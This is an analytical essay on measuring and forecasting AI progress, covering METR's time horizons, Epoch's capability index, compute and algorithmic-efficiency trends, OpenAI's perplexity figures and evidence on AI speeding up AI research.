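On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks that are more open-ended, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update also includes tests of judgment, on which models did worse than people.

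*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week would be two and a half times the 16 hours beyond which METR considered TH1.1 unreliable.

A different method gives a similar figure. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index (AECI) to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are only partly independent, because converting an index score into hours requires models with known horizons, and METR is the main source of horizon measurements.

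The new report by Kinniment and colleagues also contains a combined index, the MCI, along with robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons. An index like this is useful when tasks become very long, because analysts can infer a task's difficulty from which models solve it, without timing a person for a week. Nguyen and Fithian point out a drawback of one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside scale such as human time, but this also makes its scores harder to interpret.

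They also recommend reading horizons together with two diagnostic charts, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. One chart plots how long each task takes humans against how difficult it is for AI models. The other shows how a model's chance of success changes with task length, not just the point where it crosses 50%.

The first of these charts matters a lot for TH2. There may be another flat stretch, for example between 10 and 40 hours, like the one from 2 to 30 minutes on the older suite, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. If so, the horizon would rise sharply even if ability improved at its usual pace. A steep stretch would slow the horizon's growth, so a real acceleration in ability could look like steady growth.

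### Steady or accelerating?

The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, does not point to a new acceleration. It lies between the two recent doubling times METR published in January, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If growth had kept accelerating after 2024, the doubling time would probably be below 89 days by now, though the March correction and the change of test suite make the comparison rough.

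Faisal and Newsroom America both give the doubling time on the earlier chart as about four months. The drop from 4 to 3.6 months is 10%, about half the effect of the earlier switch to TH1.1, so the choice of tasks could account for all of it.

The evidence for an earlier acceleration is better. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. That would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three and a half months. The doubling time seems to have shortened once and then held steady, rather than continuing to shrink.

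The human times remain the weakest part of the comparison. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours. That is about three and a half doublings, or one every 3.7 months, which is close to the reported rate. If the week-long tasks take people half as long as METR assumes, and the times for shorter tasks are right, Astra's horizon would be 20 hours and the doubling time 5.2 months. If the long tasks take twice as long as assumed, the doubling time would be 2.9 months. A twofold error in the times for the longest tasks is therefore enough to turn a steady trend into a slowdown or an acceleration. Such an error is quite possible for tasks that few people, or none, have completed under observation.

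TH2 shows that growth continued past the ceiling of the old suite, but it cannot yet distinguish a steady trend from a gently accelerating one. Starting from 40 hours, a horizon that doubles every 110 days reaches about 400 hours after a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches about 570 hours. These figures differ by a factor of only 1.4, which is less than the uncertainty in some individual measurements. The interval for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, for example, ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice that estimate. Results from several models would narrow the uncertainty about the slope, but only if errors in the human times did not grow with task length.

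After two years the same two curves would differ by a factor of 13, at about 4,000 and 52,000 hours, so even a crude measurement could distinguish them. But that measurement would require very long tasks. A horizon of 400 hours is ten work weeks, and the suite would need tasks well beyond that length to set an upper limit. If four people each attempted the same 400-hour task, they would work 1,600 hours in total, so two such tasks would take more human time than METR's entire original study.

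## How many benchmarks are combined into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs only benchmark scores, so it avoids the expense of timing people. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded. No single test can rank models from both 2023 and 2026, but many models released in between were scored on both older and newer tests, and their results connect the older tests to the newer ones.

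### Capabilities, difficulties and slopes

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic function links them to the score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores rise steeply with capability when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR fixes the difficulties in advance, while Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities and difficulties together from the scores. Their method uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend over time that it finds.

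Two small OpenAI models can serve as an example. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and at 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath. Suppose nobody had tried GPT-5 nano on the easier test. Solving the formula for the gap between model and benchmark, with both slopes set to 1, gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

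If the easier test has a difficulty of 0, GPT-5 mini's score of 78% on it implies a capability of 1.27. GPT-5 mini scored 19% on FrontierMath, which implies that FrontierMath's difficulty is 1.45 higher than the model's capability, at 2.72. GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath, so its capability is 2.44 below that difficulty, at about 0.3. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-5 nano would score about 57% on the easier test, which it was not tested on.

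Two models are too few to determine the slopes, so the example assumed them. Ho and colleagues fitted all the unknowns at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To keep the connections strong, the team left out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

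### Why a point has no natural size

The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. In the paper, WinoGrande, a common-sense language test from 2019, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 index points.

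A point is a twentieth of the distance between two particular models, and how much it changes the odds of solving a problem depends on the benchmark. GPT-5 mini was 3.15 points ahead of GPT-5 nano, and its odds of solving a FrontierMath problem were 2.7 times as high. On a benchmark with a shallower slope, the same 3.15 points would raise the odds by less.

Epoch AI considers the scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* disputes this by comparing the index to IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 is not really the same as one from 115 to 130, because modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. A check by Ho and colleagues supports the objection. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well. The two formulas can put the same pair of models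 at different distances apart, and the data don't show which is right. A bend in the index could therefore come partly from the scale, so it is useful to compare the index with an outside measure such as the time horizon.

### The trend and the break of April 2024

The table gives scores for record-setting models, taken from Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis and a later Epoch AI table with 90% intervals.

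| Model | Released | December 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) |
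| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026 with 167 points, or 166 in the figures Lee reports. The frontier rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. This difference does not show a new acceleration after GPT-5, because a slow stretch at the start of the first period lowers its average.

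To find out when growth changed, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet, and picked the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to an acceleration of 90%.

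Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that do this, both favoured the break. BIC implied that the data were 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one, which is moderate evidence. An acceleration is likely, but its size is poorly known. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

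Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with a ratio of 1.95. They also tested their detection method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations that contained none. Even if the method caught every real doubling, a detection would raise the odds of a real acceleration only about 2.6-fold. This is a serious limitation when the evidence is a few months of new releases, but less serious for the 2024 break, which is supported by many later results.

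Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The test may explain the gap. Its two lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump, and the second line has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores after it. In Epoch AI's later table, the record jumped from 130 points in June 2024 to 136.6 with o1-mini in September, as much as nine or ten months of growth at the old rate.

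Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for jumps. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and compared their predictions for later models. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and other models worked best. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

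Several curves with growth that keeps accelerating also did well on individual measures, so this comparison cannot rule them out. According to Epoch AI's later ECI data, the frontier has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The pace seems to have risen once and then held, as it did for METR's horizons.

### Converting points into hours

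To compare the index with time horizons, Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured, fitted a line through about 60% of them and checked it on the others. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data. Under this formula, the horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2/3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 index points.

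Epoch AI uses a round figure of five index points per doubling of the time horizon, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* applies the same figure to the 80% horizon. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to the 131 days METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2023. The gain of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 means a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's result of 207 days for 2019 to 2025.

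Analysts chose the five points by looking at METR's data, so some of the agreement is built in. The agreement is still some evidence, because one conversion gives plausible doubling times both before and after the break, and most of the benchmarks in the index do not involve timing people.

The conversion is less reliable for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are within a tenth of a point of each other on the index, but in METR's January table Opus 4.5's horizon is about 50% longer. The mix of subjects probably accounts for some of this difference. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. METR's tasks are mostly software, so a conversion from the general index may give Claude models horizons that are too short.

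The risk is greatest where METR cannot check the result. In the spring of 2026 one analyst converted the score of Claude Mythos Preview into a 50% horizon of 87 hours, though METR could confirm only "at least 16 hours". The analyst started from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, growth after Opus 4.6 appeared to be 4.28 times as fast as before. The analyst therefore divided a doubling time of three months by 4.28 to get 0.7 months, which gave 2.86 doublings in the two months between the models.

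That multiplier depends on a single new model. The jump was about eight points, read off a graph, and at five points per doubling it would give 36 hours instead of 87. The starting point was also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so the same 2.86 doublings give anything from 36 to about 480 hours. The analyst called the numbers extremely uncertain. Converting scores at this level is difficult because METR's lower bound is compatible with all of these estimates.

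Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses a more cautious conversion to make a testable prediction. It estimates horizons of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80% from the correlation between METR's results and Anthropic's index. Compared with Naam's figure of four hours for the 80% horizon, Todd's estimate was too high by about 0.6 doublings, or a little over two months of growth. That is fairly accurate for a rough method, but the error is as large as the interval between some record-setting releases.

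Mixing versions of the index adds another error. Todd had heard that Anthropic assigned the 130 points to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June version, which made its scores too high. Epoch AI puts the two versions four points apart, which corresponds to nearly a doubling of the time horizon.

### What can distort the index

The estimated growth rate doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks are chosen. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random selections of their benchmarks, and annual growth stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units (roughly 10 to 15 points) in 95% of them, so no single test is responsible for the trend. But the whole collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and selecting from it at random can't remove that bias. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double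 its influence.

The set of benchmarks also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven new benchmarks would count towards the index. Epoch AI estimates everything jointly, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 edition, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead in the 2026 edition. Some older models moved further, and Meta's Llama 3-70B went from 119.1 to 122.6. Growth rates should therefore come from a single edition. A lead of a point or two means little, since the interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is 6.4 points wide, or about five months of growth.

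Developers may also train their models towards well-known tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing two groups of recent benchmarks, nine for which at least one leading developer had published results and ten for which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised group, or about three points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also could not detect training that improves scores on mathematics or coding tests in general, because that would raise scores in both groups.

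Some of the scores come from the developers themselves, who can choose which results to publish and how to run the tests. Epoch AI adds its own evaluations and results from independent leaderboards, which are published however well the model does. This reduces the bias from selective reporting, but testing conditions still differ. When a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. As the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 showed, changing the settings alone can raise a score by more than moving to the next generation of models. If developers have become better at finding favourable settings, some of the measured growth comes from that.

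The index has no maximum score, but it can rank the best models only with tests that they still partly fail. The newest and hardest tests are the least well calibrated. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests, because nearly all the available scores are close to zero, where the curve is flat. The index may then overrate the first models to do well on a new test until more results come in. An apparent acceleration at the frontier could therefore shrink in a later edition.

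## The view that growth is steady because its inputs grow steadily

The strongest case for extrapolating AI progress is that its causes are known and still growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to frontier AI: computing power, better algorithms and data. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown by roughly constant factors for years. If performance depends on them in a regular way, it should keep rising steadily for as long as they do.

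### From compute to error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its error measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Scaling laws describe how this error falls as developers use more compute to train larger models on more data. In their simplest form:

error = floor + A × F^(−k)

F is training compute in FLOP, and A and k are constants that researchers fit to existing models. The floor is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

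If compute grows by a factor of g every year, the removable part of the error shrinks by a factor of g^k every year. Exponential growth in compute therefore cuts the removable error by a constant percentage each year. If k is 0.05, for example, fivefold annual growth cuts it by 7.7% a year. Halving the removable error takes about a million times as much compute, which developers would reach in less than nine years at fivefold growth but, in practice, never by adding a fixed amount each year.

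The law predicts a model's error, which is not the same as what the model can do. Genewein and colleagues describe the usual relation between compute and capability as a phase of rapid improvement followed by a plateau. A steady fall in error could therefore mean slow progress on one task and a sudden jump on another. The formula does not imply that time horizons should double at a constant rate, so that part of the argument depends on the measured trends.

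### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. The product of these two rates accounts for the whole increase. Five more years of fivefold growth would raise the compute of the largest training runs about 3,000-fold.

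The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Training runs can keep outpacing chip supply only while leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips or run them for longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* and *Longest training run* explain why neither that share nor the length of a run can grow indefinitely.

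Least is known about the training compute of the newest models, because the companies that make the leading closed models mostly keep it secret. In Epoch AI's summary, the largest known run was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic has since stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from early December. That figure includes post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from text. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, not all of them, so the strongest ones may have used more.

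Even with that caveat, Anthropic's figure is surprisingly low. It is a fifth of Grok 4's compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 25 times Anthropic's figure. Yet some of the models that figure covers advanced the frontier.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to time pressure. Competitors were beating OpenAI at coding, and scaling up post-training on a very large model would have taken more testing and high-quality data than the schedule allowed, so OpenAI put the effort into a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that even the richest companies have to wait for data centres large enough to keep up exponential growth.

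The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, but these do not always produce the best model. When a smaller run does, better algorithms or more post-training must have made up the difference.

### How analysts estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a new method reaches the same performance with less compute. The most direct way to measure it is to find two models with equal scores and different release dates:

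yearly gain = (older model's compute / newer model's compute)^(1/years between them)

If the newer model came out 18 months later and needed a tenth of the compute, the gain is 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6-fold a year. Ho and colleagues made this calculation for several pairs and got results from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. They call the method "quite unreliable", and the exponent is one reason. If a model needed a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, the formula would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

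Estimates fitted to many models over a longer period are lower and more stable. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Genewein and colleagues report a similar rate for language models. They also cite the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues, which is based on combined benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

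The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Reasoning improves a model's benchmark scores but not its prediction of text. Estimates based on benchmarks therefore include reasoning as a gain in efficiency, while those based on prediction error leave it out. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model then looks very efficient, because its training compute excludes the compute used for the large model.

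The scale at which researchers make the comparison may matter even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, or 2.7-fold a year. In small models, trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements its researchers tested together raised efficiency only 7.9-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's algorithmic progress might have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

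Some of what analysts record as algorithmic progress results from scaling up, mainly because newer designs have a larger advantage over older ones when both get more compute. A slowdown in compute would therefore also reduce the measured gains from algorithms, which is a problem for anyone who treats the two as separate sources of growth.

### Effective compute, worked through

If each year training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The next table holds training compute growth at fivefold and varies the efficiency gain.

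| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time | Growth after three years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.1 months | 3,375-fold |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 2.4 months | 27,000-fold |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 125,000-fold |

The large uncertainty in the last column mostly cancels out in a plain extrapolation. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, each past step in capability took more effective compute than analysts thought, and each future step will too. As long as both inputs keep growing at their past rates, the forecast for capability is the same.

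The estimate of efficiency gains matters once one input changes pace. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, effective compute would double one fewer time each year. With a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, that means 2.9 doublings a year instead of 3.9, a slowdown of about 26%. With a tenfold gain, it means 4.6 instead of 5.6, a slowdown of about 18%. A forecaster who attributes most of the growth to algorithms therefore has less reason to worry about a chip shortage, unless algorithmic progress itself depends on scale.

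### OpenAI's record of its prediction error

Until recently, outsiders had little information about how far the error of the leading models had actually fallen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed figures going back to GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, before post-training. The measure is log-perplexity:

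log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain on average as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table converts the published scores, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
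|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These differences look small next to the change in what the models can do. Pachocki says the measure has been OpenAI's main guide to progress in pretraining for years, and that major new abilities appeared as it fell. He also says nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which score. The measure may therefore be useful for predicting that something is about to improve, but not for predicting what.

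Pachocki wants developers to publish comparable scores and agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not exceed a limit until they reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit and no date. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most developers use different data and tokenizers, so their scores would not be comparable. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring error per byte of text instead of per token.

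It is hard to tell from the score how fast models are improving because nobody knows the score's floor. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 16% of the removable error if the floor is zero, but 37% if it is 0.5. Pachocki expects the score to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, but also expects each small gain to bring a larger leap in ability, so ability could be growing rapidly even as the curve flattens.

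OpenAI's own curve was far from steady. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that the score, where lower is better, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply during 2026. OpenAI attributes the steep part mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation by its own models.

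The ECI follows a very different pattern. GPT-5.2 scores about 26 points higher than GPT-4, though their pretraining errors were nearly the same. The ECI frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, through the end of the flat stretch in pretraining error and the steep fall that followed. Thezvi concludes that, at least at OpenAI, almost all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

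The exact shape of the curve is open to doubt, partly because the test text is a small sample of OpenAI's internal code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for that. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and later models look worse than they are. The flat stretch could therefore hide some real progress. But the effect would have to be large to restore a smooth link from compute through pretraining error to capability, and OpenAI has published no evidence of an effect that large.

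### Agreement across fields

The breadth of progress also supports the argument from inputs. More compute and better general methods should raise performance in many fields at once, whereas tricks for passing programming tests would raise it only in programming. Performance has largely risen across fields, and METR has found exponential trends outside software. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved at similar rates in image recognition and in language, although the two fields use different data and developed separately for years. Genewein and colleagues also cite a gain of about threefold a year in the efficiency of running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

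Fields with similar growth rates can still have very different horizons. If the horizons in two fields double every four months but one is 100 times shorter, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years. If the lagging field's horizon doubles every eight months instead, the gap widens.

Some measures don't fit the pattern. WeirdML V2, for example, showed no acceleration. Agreement between fields also doesn't mean growth will continue if the common cause weakens. The same few companies train the record-setting models in nearly every field, so a problem with compute or funding would slow them all at once.

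### Is the explanation circular?

Analysts don't observe effective compute directly. They can count the operations in a training run, but they calculate algorithmic efficiency from test results. When scores rise faster than expected, they raise their estimate of efficiency, and effective compute then seems to explain the scores. Because this explanation can be adjusted to fit any result, it doesn't predict what the scores will be.

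Defenders can avoid this circularity by setting the rate of efficiency gains in advance and testing the forecast on later models or different benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that independent teams challenge the assumptions of compute-based models and compare their predictions with what happens, as climate modellers and economic forecasters do. Researchers can also train models with and without a given improvement and measure the saving. So far, as the factor of 7.9 shows, small-scale experiments of this kind reproduce very little of the total.

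The acceleration of 2024 is hard to explain on this view. Training compute grew at about the same rate before and after it, yet the ECI began to rise almost twice as fast. A forecaster in 2023 who used the fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency would have expected the slower rate to continue. One could say afterwards that reasoning models were a jump in efficiency, and in a sense they were, but that jump is inferred from the same scores it is supposed to explain.

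The development of reasoning models also suggests that smooth growth may be the sum of a few large advances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A better division of compute between model size and training text accounts for most of the rest. Genewein and colleagues instead credit many small improvements. The difference matters for forecasts because hundreds of small improvements will average out to a steady rate, while two or three large ones may not.

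Progress that comes in steps can still produce a dependable trend if the steps keep coming. AI chip performance per dollar has grown an average of 49% a year since 2023, but according to Epoch AI it was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Similarly, post-training seems to have driven progress at OpenAI while pretraining stood still, and pretraining then started to improve again. Companies with enough money and researchers can shift their effort to whatever currently gives the best return. This is probably the best defence of the steady-growth view, but it means the underlying cause is the industry's total effort, which is much harder to measure than training compute.

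It also leaves open when the next large advance will come. If such advances arrive at random, once every three years on average, the chance that none arrives in a given three-year period is 37%. More researchers, or AI systems that do part of the research, could shorten the average wait. Two or three past advances are too few to estimate that average with any confidence, even if the curve they produced is smooth.

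## The view that AI is now speeding up its own development

If AI systems do part of the research, the pace of progress depends on how good those systems are, as well as on how many researchers and chips a company has. A better model lets researchers write code faster and try more ideas, which leads to the next model sooner, and that model helps even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the first half of this loop inside the company. Staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, AI agents wrote and edited whole files. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's new production code, according to Benzinga (2026).

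Hardly anyone disputes that this feedback exists, but people disagree about how strong it is. The usual name for it, recursive self-improvement, also causes confusion. In a July note from METR (2026), two researchers found that some people use the term for any feedback from models to better models, some only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others only for development without humans. The researchers prefer to ask whether the feedback can produce a "self-sustaining acceleration".

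### When the loop sustains itself

The two researchers and seven other economists modeled the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They show that the acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%.

A simplified loop with invented numbers shows why the product matters. Suppose a model that is 10% more capable raises research output by 8%, an elasticity of 0.8, and 8% more research output makes the next model 4% more capable, an elasticity of 0.5. The product is 0.4. The first gain of 10% then leads to further gains of 4%, 1.6%, 0.64% and so on, which add up to about 17%. In general:

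growth = outside growth / (1 − e)

Here e is the product of the elasticities, and outside growth is the growth that people, chips and money would produce without feedback. An e of 0.5 doubles the growth rate and 0.75 quadruples it, but growth still stops if the outside inputs stop growing. When e is 1, each round of improvement is as large as the last, so growth continues even if the outside inputs stop growing, and when e is above 1, growth accelerates.

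Cunningham and colleagues estimated roughly from existing data that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening. The July note calls the estimates behind such calculations very loose. The least certain factor is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. An acceleration could also stall for lack of data or computing power, or because models become good at a kind of research that does not carry over to other abilities. The two researchers consider none of these obstacles proven and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

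### What AI agents achieve on their own

METR has tried to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research by comparing what research costs when AI agents do it and when people do it. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending at which agents become more expensive than people. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The Decoder reported that contestants had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, per 1% gain in speed, and most of that time went into ideas that failed.

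Six AI models then tried to improve on the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. At the estimated cost of human improvements, that amount would buy a gain of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. METR stresses that the human cost estimate is very uncertain. The models also started from code that people had already improved many times, so few easy gains were left.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. The robot speeds up the harvest until that fruit is gone. For AI to keep speeding up its own development, each new model has to be able to do harder research tasks than the last.

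Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI is taking on more of the company's research. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that the share of this research led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and if Claude leads the easier work, its share of the progress is smaller than its share of the work. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. The last part of that forecast is especially doubtful because the share can't exceed 100%, and a straight line through the February and August figures would pass that limit in early 2028.

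### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress inside an AI company comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it access to their models and free usage.

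METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's own index. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023.

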